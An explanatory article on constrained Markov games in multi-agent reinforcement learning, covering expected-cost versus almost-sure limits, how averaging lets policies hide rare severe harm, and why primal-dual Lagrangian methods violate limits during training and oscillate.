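# Expected-cost and almost-sure constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning

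## What is a constrained Markov game?

A constrained Markov game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, or agents, that act in the same changing environment, collect rewards, and must keep one or more costs within fixed limits. The agents might be cars at a junction, with a limit on collisions, or users of a phone network, with a limit on delay. The model comes from game theory and operations research, and has become a common way to express safety requirements in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an effective model for that purpose.

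### From one agent to several

With a single agent, the environment is in some *state* at every step. The state contains everything that affects what can happen next, which for a car means its own position and speed and those of the vehicles around it. The agent picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state, so its choices can be random. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states, actions and rewards.

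Chance enters twice, through the policy and through the environment, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. The usual objective averages over them:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all trajectories the policy $\pi$ can produce, weighted by their probability. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. This setting is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) builds the single-agent theory of safe learning on it.

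A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has $n$ agents instead of one. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, and the joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has its own policy $\pi_i$ and reward function $r_i$, and the joint policy $\pi$ describes how all the agents act together. The reward functions may be identical, which makes the game cooperative, or they may conflict. In either case, how well an agent's policy performs depends on the other agents' policies. For example, a way of driving that works well among cautious drivers may work badly among reckless ones.

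### Adding a limit on cost

The constrained version adds a cost function $c(s,\mathbf{a})$, which attaches a second number to each state and joint action: 1 if the cars collide, for instance, and 0 if they do not. It also adds a *budget* $d$, the largest amount of cost that the constraint allows. The standard form of the limit copies the form of the objective:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\le d.$$

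This is the *expected-cost constraint*. A game may have several such constraints, each with its own cost function and budget. A joint policy is *feasible* if it satisfies them all.

A constraint states the tolerated level of cost directly. A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward, so that the agents have one number to maximise, but someone must then choose the weight on the cost. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may break the limit unless that weight is carefully tuned. Some methods still solve the constrained game by putting a weight on the cost, as in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025).

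Papers add up cost in different ways, so readers need to know which method a paper uses to interpret its budget. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2021) multiplies the discounted sum by one minus the discount factor, which turns the total into a weighted average per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step then comes to 1 instead of 100. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues) drops discounting and limits the long-run average cost per step, so a burst of cost early on does not affect the average. Other papers stop the game after a fixed number of steps and simply add the costs.

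Limits on expected cost were studied in single-agent problems before they were applied to games, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak trace the single-agent theory back to Derman and Klein. In 1994, Shimkin's *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints* added limits on a player's average costs to stochastic games and analysed the special case in which two players have opposed interests and only one is constrained. Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz introduced the general model in 2000 in *Constrained Markov Games: Nash Equilibria*, which Jaśkiewicz and Nowak credit as the first study of constrained games with any number of players and finitely many states and actions. In that model, according to a later summary by Altman and colleagues, all the players jointly control one process, observe its state, and know all past actions.

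Much of this early work was aimed at telecommunications. In one example from Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, an audio application minimizes data loss while keeping its delay under a bound. This bound is a quality requirement that a user sets for its own traffic, which is quite different from a rule such as "do not collide".

### Whose limit, and whose actions

The audio application and the colliding cars differ in who has to respect the limit, but in both cases more than one agent's behaviour determines whether the limit holds.

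A limit on a car's fuel use can be private in every sense. The car has its own budget, and if its consumption depends only on how it drives, it can check the limit without knowing anything about the others. The delay of an audio application also has a single owner, but it depends on how much traffic everyone else sends. A collision limit belongs to all the cars at once. Wherever the cost depends on the joint actions of several agents, the constraint is *coupled*, and both the delay and the collision limit are of this kind. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, use the junction to show why safety needs such constraints: nobody can tell from one car's action alone whether a crash will follow. (A potential game, the class in their title, is one where a single function tracks how much any agent gains or loses by changing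 its own policy. Every cooperative game belongs to it.)

Coupling makes it important how the agents randomise. Under a *product policy* each agent makes its own random choice, independently of the others, given the state. The probability of a joint action is then a product of individual probabilities:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

Under a *correlated policy*, the agents' random choices may depend on a shared signal. For example, two agents who each choose between action 1 and action 2 could watch the same coin flip and both choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails. The pairs (1,1) and (2,2) then each occur half the time, and the mixed pairs never occur. No product policy can produce this distribution, because each agent would have to choose 1 sometimes and 2 sometimes, and if they did so independently, their choices would sometimes differ.

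A product policy makes the agents' actions independent only given the state, so agents can still coordinate through what they observe in the state. If the state includes a traffic light that both drivers can see, each driver can follow the light with its own policy, and the two will coordinate without any further signal. A correlated policy goes beyond a product policy only when the agents share a source of randomness outside the state.

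If the whole group is treated as one large agent whose action is the joint action, the solution is a probability distribution over joint actions. Alatur and colleagues explain that this distribution may not factor into separate policies that the agents can carry out independently. Most of the game-theoretic literature therefore works with product policies from the start. In the model of Altman and colleagues, the players do not even see one another's states or actions.

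### A two-agent game

Alatur and colleagues give an example with two agents, one state and one step. Each agent picks action 1 or action 2, and both receive the same reward.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Shared reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The cost is 1 if both agents pick action 2, which can be thought of as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The budget is 1/2. Because the game lasts one step, the expected cost is the probability of a collision.

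If both agents always pick action 1, they earn a reward of 3 and never collide, so the expected cost is 0, which is within the budget. If both always pick action 2, they earn a reward of 4 but collide every time. The expected cost is then 1, twice the budget, so this policy is infeasible despite its higher reward.

### Equilibrium when the limit binds everyone

Agents with different reward functions will rarely agree on a best joint policy, so game theory looks for a stable one. In a *Nash equilibrium* no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A constraint complicates the definition, since a change that raises an agent's reward may break the limit. Alatur and colleagues deal with this by counting only the changes that leave the joint policy feasible. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and collect the policies still open to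 agent $i$ in the set

$$\Pi_i^C(\pi_{-i})=\{\pi_i : (\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ \text{is feasible}\}.$$

A joint policy $\pi^*$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium if it is itself feasible and if, for every agent $i$,

$$J_{r_i}(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\le J_{r_i}(\pi^*)\quad\text{for all }\pi_i\in\Pi_i^C(\pi^*_{-i}).$$

In a constrained Markov game, the other agents affect which policies an agent may use as well as how much reward those policies earn, whereas in an ordinary game they affect only the reward. Suppose that in the two-agent game agent 1 picks action 2 with probability $p$ and agent 2 independently picks it with probability $q$. They collide with probability $pq$, so the constraint is $pq\le 1/2$. Agent 2 and its reward stay the same throughout, but its choice of $q$ is restricted once $p$ exceeds $1/2$. If agent 1 picks action 2 at most half the time, agent 2 may use any $q$. If agent 1 picks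 it 80% of the time, agent 2 may pick it at most 62.5% of the time, and if agent 1 always picks it, agent 2 may pick it at most 50% of the time.

The policy in which both agents always pick action 1 is an equilibrium in this sense. If only one agent switches to action 2, it breaks no limit, but the shared reward drops from 3 to 2.

Altman and colleagues use a slightly different definition, suited to limits that belong to individual players. A player considering a change has to respect only its own limits, even if the change pushes another player over budget. The two definitions coincide when all players have the same cost function and budget, as with a single limit on collisions. They can differ in the phone network, where one user's extra traffic may push another user's delay over its limit.

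Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that an equilibrium exists for discounted games with bounded costs, under mild continuity assumptions and the *Slater condition*. This condition requires that, whatever state-based policies the other agents follow, each agent can respond with a policy that keeps its costs strictly below its budgets. In the equilibrium they obtain, each agent's policy depends only on the current state, not on the history of play.

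The two-agent game easily satisfies the condition, because an agent that always picks action 1 brings the expected cost down to zero, whatever the other agent does. A car that other vehicles can hit no matter how it drives may well fail the condition, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The proof requires an agent's best replies to vary without abrupt jumps as the others' behaviour changes. Without the condition, a tiny change in that behaviour could abruptly change the set of replies the agent is permitted. Altman and colleagues, who use a stronger version of the condition for long-run average costs, note that this kind of failure can occur even with a single player.

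### Forms that a limit can take

A constraint can also bound quantities other than an expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the common alternatives for a single agent, and replacing the single action with the joint action extends them to games. In the table below, $H$ is the last step, $\delta$ is a tolerated probability, $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is a set of states to avoid, and $d_{\text{step}}$ is a limit on the cost of one step.

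| The limit applies to | Formula |
|---|---|
| The expectation of the total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\big]\le d$ |
| The probability of a violation | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some}\ t\le H\big]\le\delta$ |
| The total cost of every trajectory, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\le d\big]=1$ |
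| The cost of every step, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\le d_{\text{step}}\big]=1\ \text{for all}\ t\le H$ |

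## What does a limit on expected cost allow?

The expected-cost constraint in the first row of that table limits only the average total cost, and policies that behave very differently can have the same average. A designer who writes "do not disable another agent" as such a limit needs to know what a policy may still do when it meets the limit exactly.

### The constraint as an average over states

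Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the discounted form of the constraint measures. Their motivating case is a group of buildings on one power network, each with its own energy controller, where uncoordinated controllers can push the voltage out of its safe range. Their main tool is the *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. If $p_t^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $t$ under the joint policy $\pi$, then

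$$\mu_\gamma^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p_t^\pi(s).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1, so the occupation measure is a probability distribution. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, the measure is almost the distribution of starting states, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, it approaches the long-run distribution, if one exists. In between, it mostly describes the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, called the *effective horizon*. At $\gamma=0.99$, these are the first 100 steps, which account for about 63% of the total weight.

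The same definition works for pairs of state and joint action. With bounded costs, the order of summing over steps and averaging over trajectories makes no difference, and the expected discounted cost becomes an ordinary mean:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,\mathbf{a})\sim\mu_\gamma^\pi}\big[c(s,\mathbf{a})\big].$$

A budget of $d$ on the discounted total is therefore a limit of $(1-\gamma)d$ on the mean cost under the occupation measure. With $d=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the mean may be at most 0.1. Tabas and colleagues object that you can't infer a distribution's tail from its mean, and that this mean matches no well-known measure of risk. They modify the penalty so that it controls a probability or a tail average instead.

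The occupation measure also doesn't show which visits belong to the same trajectory. Suppose a robot spends, on average, a tenth of its discounted time blocking a fire exit. It might block the exit for a tenth of every episode, or for the whole of one episode in ten. The measure is the same in both cases, so a limit on expected cost allows both or neither.

### Five kinds of averaging

If the budget is 10 per episode, with no discounting, a policy that costs exactly 10 every time complies. So does one that costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth, because its expected cost is also 10. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that an algorithm that responds only to the gap between average cost and budget gets the same signal from both policies.

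They ran trained policies for 100 episodes each on simulated robot navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. On one task, policies from Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep every update within the limit, had a mean cost of 19, but their ten most costly episodes averaged 139. These figures are averages over three training runs. The policies had a return of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms. CPO on this task was the only one of nine combinations of algorithm and task with a mean cost within the budget. The other eight had mean costs between 47 and 87, so they violate the expected-cost constraint and are little evidence of what it allows.

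Averaging over trajectories includes averaging over their starting states. If a car has 20 equally likely starting positions, drives safely from 19 of them and always crashes from the last, its expected number of crashes per trip is 0.05. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) treats this averaging as a separate cause of failed safety guarantees.

A limit on expected discounted cost also averages over time, and discounting gives later harm less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, step 500 has weight $0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$, so about 150 collisions at that step count as much as one at the start. A policy that avoids collisions for 500 steps and then collides at every step forever has a total discounted cost of about 0.66, which meets a budget of 1. An agent that cannot avoid some harm may therefore meet the limit by postponing it. Adding up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps removes this effect,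 but a policy can still concentrate its cost in a few moments. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about isolated unsafe actions.

Averaging across states becomes a problem when the cost can be negative. Tabas and colleagues define a state as safe when a function $C(s)$ is at most 0, and the algorithm they analyse limits the average of that function. A negative cost in one state can then offset a violation in another. Suppose a power line is rated at 100 kilowatts, the cost is the load minus 100, and the budget is 0. If the load is 60 kilowatts for 90% of the discounted time and 460 for the other 10%, the mean load is exactly 100. The policy satisfies the constraint, even though the line may well burn out. Setting the cost to 0 at or below the rating and making it positive above the rating prevents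 this offsetting.

A shared limit can also average over agents. Suppose five robots work in a warehouse, the cost is the number of robots disabled in an episode, and the limit on expected cost is 1. A policy that disables each robot in one episode out of five complies, and so does one that disables the same robot in every episode and never the other four. Separate limits of 0.2 per robot rule out the second policy, but they still permit a policy that disables all five together in one episode out of five. Tabas and colleagues raise the related point that some agents may have to give up more reward than others to keep a limit that protects the whole system, but they leave the question open.

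Finally, agents can average the cost over their own random choices. In the two-agent game, if each agent independently picks action 2 with probability $\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71, they collide half the time, which the budget of 1/2 allows. According to Alatur and colleagues, this is the best feasible policy for independent agents, with a reward of about 3.09. Agents that never collide can earn 3, so the optimal policy gains about 0.09 by allowing collisions in half of the games on average.

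Randomising in this way is common in constrained problems. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, following Altman's 1999 textbook, that deterministic policies are generally not enough once there is a constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how a random policy can mix strategies to meet a bound exactly. If the forbidden behaviour earns more reward, maximising reward favours including as much of it as the bound allows.

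There is some evidence that trained agents use the allowance. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compared standard single-agent algorithms under cost limits of 0 and 15. On the easier tasks, such as keeping to a speed limit, the higher cost limit made the policies markedly less safe, in line with the new allowance, and brought little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

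### What the bound guarantees

For a cost that is never negative, the mean does say something about the tail. Let $C$ be the total cost of a trajectory and $a$ any positive number. On trajectories where $C\ge a$, the cost is at least $a$, and on all others it is at least 0. Therefore

$$C\ge a\,\mathbf{1}[C\ge a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[C\ge a]$ is 1 if $C\ge a$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\ge a\,\mathbb{P}_\pi[C\ge a]$. If the expected cost is within the budget $d$, it follows that

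$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[C\ge a]\le\frac{d}{a}.$$

This is *Markov's inequality*. Under a budget of 10, at most one episode in ten can cost 100 or more, and at most one in a hundred can cost 1,000 or more. The earlier policy that costs 100 in one episode out of ten reaches the bound exactly, so the mean alone cannot give a tighter one. The argument fails if $C$ can be negative.

The inequality is least informative about how often the cost exceeds the budget itself. A policy with a cost of 10.1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 9.999, so it satisfies a budget of 10 despite exceeding it in nearly every episode.

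When the cost counts violations without discounting, setting $a=1$ shows that the probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number. Wachi and colleagues derive the same bound by summing the probability of a violation at each step. The bound is useful only for budgets below 1, and it can be far above the true probability. If one episode in a thousand contains 100 violations and the rest contain none, the expected number is 0.1 but the probability of a violation is only 0.001.

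Discounting weakens this guarantee. A violation with cost 1 at or before step $T$ adds at least $\gamma^T$ to the total, so the probability of such a violation is at most $d/\gamma^T$. For $d=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is about 0.027 over the first 100 steps. Over the first 500 steps it is about 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

These guarantees apply to the true expected cost, but in practice a designer has only an estimate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an exact value would require averaging over infinitely many trajectories. Rare, severe outcomes are the hardest to detect. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 20,000 in one episode per thousand and none otherwise. Its expected cost is 20, twice a budget of 10, yet about 90% of tests with 100 episodes would record no cost.

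The safety theorem in the same paper shows that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy selected for execution keeps its *expected* cost within the budget. The cost of a single trajectory may still exceed the budget.

### A budget of zero

The picture changes when the budget is zero. If $C$ is never negative and its mean is 0, Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb{P}_\pi[C\ge a]=0$ for every positive $a$, however small. Applying this to $a=1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13$ and so on leaves no probability for any positive cost:

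$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mathbb{P}_\pi[C=0]=1.$$

The expected-cost constraint with a zero budget is therefore an *almost-sure constraint*, which every trajectory satisfies with probability one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence for a damage signal that is either 0 or 1. Wagner and colleagues use it to apply standard algorithms to tasks where no violation is acceptable.

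If costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero rules out all five kinds of averaging. Every step has a positive discount weight, so even a very late violation adds to the total, and a sum of harms to several agents is zero only if each harm is zero. In the two-agent game, a zero budget allows only policies in which at least one agent always picks action 1.

But the equivalence holds only at exactly zero. A learner that reduces the expected number of violations to 0.01 is close to the expected-cost limit, but one episode in a hundred may still contain a collision. Violations were often much more frequent in experiments by Wagner and colleagues, who compared their own method with ten existing algorithms whose limits were set to zero. On a difficult navigation task called Point Goal, the safest method kept 88% of episodes free of violations, and it earned negative reward.

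A zero budget also conflicts with an assumption behind many convergence proofs. The Slater condition appeared earlier as a requirement on each agent's replies to the others. In its basic form, it asks for at least one policy $\bar\pi$ that meets the limit with a margin $\xi>0$:

$$J_c(\bar\pi)\le d-\xi.$$

With $d=0$, a policy whose expected cost is strictly below $d$ would need a negative expected cost, which is impossible when the cost is never negative. A perfectly safe policy may exist, but its expected cost would equal $d$.

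The margin matters to algorithms that enforce a limit through a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost that they subtract from the reward. In the single-agent problem, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, Slater's condition ensures that pricing the cost leads to the same best value as solving the constrained problem directly. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal feasible policy and $\lambda^*$ the price at which the two values agree. At that price, no policy can have a higher value than $J_r(\pi^*)$, and this includes the cautious policy $\bar\pi$:

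$$J_r(\pi^*)\ge J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\big(d-J_c(\bar\pi)\big)\ge J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi.$$

Rearranging gives a ceiling on the price:

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

If the best feasible policy earns 100 and a cautious one earns 60 while staying 10 below the cost limit, the Lagrange multiplier is at most 4. With a margin of 0.1, the bound rises to 400, and it goes to infinity as the margin goes to zero. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) derives a bound of this form. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) assumes Slater's condition throughout and defends it as mild because designers usually know some policy that satisfies the limit strictly. This is reasonable for a positive budget, but no policy can strictly satisfy a zero budget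 on a non-negative cost.

Results for several agents rely on similar assumptions. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) uses Slater's condition to show that a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists for a team whose members see only part of the state. Alatur and colleagues bound the number of samples their learning algorithm needs, and this bound grows with the inverse square of the margin.

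These proofs assume Slater's condition, but other proofs may not need it. Wagner and colleagues study an update that must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available to it. They prove that, in single-agent problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to zero cost and the best reward possible at that cost, provided zero-cost policies exist. However, for an agent that learns from data collected by another policy, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs a case without Slater's condition in which zero violation cannot be guaranteed.

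### Where an average is the right limit

A limit on expected cost suits harm that adds up and that later savings can offset. Wagner and colleagues name resource consumption and wear as examples. If the price of electricity stays the same, a delivery van that uses 12 kilowatt-hours one day and 8 the next costs its owner the same as a van that uses 10 on both days. Wear on brake pads can work in a similar way, and so can bandwidth on a link where excess traffic waits. Over many independent episodes with a fixed policy, the average cost settles near its expected value, and that average is what matters to someone who pays the total.

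A cumulative budget also lets the policy determine when costs occur. *FISAR* (2020) argues that when an agent is allowed a certain amount of violation over an episode, dividing that amount among individual steps in advance is infeasible. Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure formulations, which are stricter, usually lead to lower reward, and Tabas and colleagues consider constant safety in a random system too difficult to achieve and sometimes too conservative. Expected cost also adds up the same way reward does, so an algorithm can combine the two into one signal and reuse ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

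A budget for energy or wear usually has a meaning outside the algorithm, such as a sum of money, but a budget for collisions is harder to interpret. According to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the threshold often needs much tuning, and a positive average cost is incompatible with a rule that must hold in every state. Wagner and colleagues likewise argue that using a positive threshold for catastrophic failures confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting.

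Even for energy, a limit on expected cost is not always suitable. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative limits with an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger, and Wagner and colleagues give a similar example of a robot on a mission. Limiting expected consumption does not ensure that the car reaches the charger. Suppose the battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours, and the car needs 40 on nine trips out of ten and 100 on the tenth. The average of 46 is within the battery's capacity, but the car runs out of power on one trip in ten. The battery therefore needs a limit that holds on every trip. An expected limit does work for the owner's electricity bill, because lower costs on some trips can offset higher costs on others.

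## Why do primal-dual methods break the limit in training and oscillate?

Even where an average is the right thing to limit, as with the electricity bill, the usual learning algorithms exceed the limit during training, and many never settle on a single policy that stays within it. Both problems come from how these algorithms set the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight they give to cost relative to reward.

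### Two alternating updates

The *Lagrangian* combines the reward and the limit in one number. For a joint policy $\pi$ and a price $\lambda\ge 0$, it is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

If a policy is over budget, a high enough price pushes this number as low as one likes. If the policy is within budget, the lowest value is $J_r(\pi)$, at a price of zero. The policy that does best at its own worst price is therefore the best feasible policy, and the constrained problem becomes

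$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,L(\pi,\lambda).$$

A *primal-dual method* searches for the policy (the "primal" variable) and the price (the "dual" variable) together. Each iteration $k$ has two updates:

1. The agents take the current price $\lambda_k$ as given and improve their policy on the combined reward $r-\lambda_k c$, using any ordinary reinforcement learning method. The result is $\pi_k$.
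2. The algorithm estimates the expected cost of $\pi_k$ and moves the price in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\big\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. If a policy is 3 units over the limit, the multiplier rises by $3\eta$. If it is 3 units under, the multiplier falls by $3\eta$, but never below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agents for causing harm.

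The cost limit enters only through the update to the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty. That update raises the multiplier only after the agents have run a policy that exceeds the limit, so a multiplier that starts too low is corrected through violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so the agents may go through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

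### The price path in the two-agent game

In the two-agent game the budget is 1/2. Suppose a single optimiser picks the best joint action for the current multiplier $\lambda$. The combined reward is 3 if both agents choose action 1, $4-\lambda$ if both choose action 2, and 2 if they choose different actions, so a mixed pair is never the best choice. The optimiser therefore has both agents choose action 2 and collide when $\lambda$ is below 1, and has both choose action 1 and avoid each other when $\lambda$ is above 1.

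The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.05. With a step size of 0.2, each collision raises it by $0.2\times(1-\tfrac12)=0.1$, and each game without a collision lowers it by 0.1.

| Iteration | Price | Joint action | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | (2,2) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | (2,2) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | (2,2) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.05 | (1,1) | 0 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.95 | (2,2) | 1 | 0.92 |
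| 13 | 1.05 | (1,1) | 0 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.95 | (2,2) | 1 | 0.55 |

The agents collide in each of the first ten iterations. From then on the multiplier alternates between 1.05 and 0.95, and the agents alternate between never colliding and always colliding. The average cost is 0.505 after 1,000 iterations and tends to 1/2. The average reward tends to 3.5, which is the most that any joint policy can achieve within the cost limit. Two agents who follow the same coin toss would have an expected cost of 1/2 and an expected reward of 3.5 in every iteration, but the algorithm never produces that policy.

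A smaller step size causes more collisions at the start. At 0.02, the multiplier needs about 95 collisions to reach 1, and the behaviour still alternates between the same two extremes afterwards. A high starting multiplier avoids the initial run of collisions. When it starts at 1.95, the agents play safe for ten iterations, and then the same alternation begins.

Knowing the right Lagrange multiplier in advance wouldn't help either. At a multiplier of exactly 1, both joint actions are worth 3, so always colliding scores the same as never colliding or any mixture of the two. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) discuss this as the "scalarization fallacy" in *ReLOAD*. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained one may not. Maximising the combined reward at the best fixed multiplier can therefore return a policy that breaks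 the limit.

### Why the policy and the price circle each other

Most learning agents change their policy gradually, so they don't jump between extremes as the optimiser above does. They still cycle, and the two-agent game shows why. Let $x$ be the probability that both agents choose action 2, and suppose that otherwise both choose action 1. The expected reward is $3+x$ and the expected cost is $x$, so

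$$L=3+x-\lambda\big(x-\tfrac12\big).$$

The solution is $x=\tfrac12$ and $\lambda=1$. Writing $u=x-\tfrac12$ and $v=\lambda-1$ for the distances from it gives

$$L=3.5-uv.$$

This function is *bilinear*: with either variable fixed, it is a straight line in the other. The solution at $u=v=0$ is a *saddle point*, where neither the policy nor the price can improve its own side of the problem by moving alone. A gradient step for each gives

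$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta v_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+\eta u_k.$$

Squaring and adding these two equations makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$u_{k+1}^2+v_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(u_k^2+v_k^2).$$

Every step takes the pair further from the solution, however small the step size. Moskovitz and colleagues give the same proof, which they credit to Daskalakis and co-authors, for the problem of minimising $xy$ over $x$ and maximising it over $y$. The distance grows because each step is at right angles to the line from the pair to the solution. At $\eta=0.2$ it grows by about 2% per step, or 87% over a full circle (about 32 steps), until the probability reaches 0 or 1.

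The multiplier always lags the collision rate by about a quarter of a cycle. It rises while collisions are too frequent, so it peaks when they have fallen to exactly the permitted rate. Because it is then well above 1, collisions keep falling. The multiplier now drops too, but collisions can't increase again until it falls below 1, and by then they are far below the permitted rate.

Stooke and colleagues found this quarter-cycle lag when training a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, and recognised it from control engineering. The standard update to the Lagrange multiplier adds up all past violations, which engineers call *integral control*, and a badly tuned integral controller overshoots its target in the same way. The team also saw oscillation, or overshoot with slow recovery, in most of the environments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

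The bilinear form also appears beyond the small game. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupation measure over states and actions. So for one agent, or for a group that one optimiser controls, the Lagrangian of any constrained problem is bilinear in the occupation measure and the Lagrange multiplier.

### Violations that cancel on paper

Many convergence theorems for these methods are correct and still say little about safety during training. The price update shows how this can be. Since the price never moves below what the update formula adds, summing over $K$ iterations gives

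$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\le\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, so does the total on the left, and the average violation goes to zero as $K$ grows. In the two-agent game, the total is 5 after the first ten collisions and then alternates between 4.5 and 5 forever. But each safe iteration adds $-\tfrac12$ to the total, which cancels one collision. If only the positive terms count, the total is 27.5 after 100 iterations and 252.5 after 1,000.

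Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this *error cancellation* and separate two measures of accumulated violation. In the notation used here they are

$$R_{\text{weak}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad R_{\text{strong}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\,J_c(\pi_k)-d\big\}.$$

An algorithm that is unsafe in every second episode can have a weak regret of zero, because weak regret lets very safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Strong regret does not allow this offset. Müller and colleagues attribute the cancellation to real oscillation in the algorithms, so a sharper proof for the same algorithm would not remove it. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reaches the same diagnosis and notes that algorithms that solve the constrained problem directly as a linear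 program achieve guarantees without cancellation. Those algorithms are harder to scale to large problems, which is why primal-dual methods remain popular.

Müller and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which the reward conflicted with the constraint. Over five runs, the standard primal-dual algorithm had the better weak regret, but its individual policies kept violating the constraint throughout the experiment.

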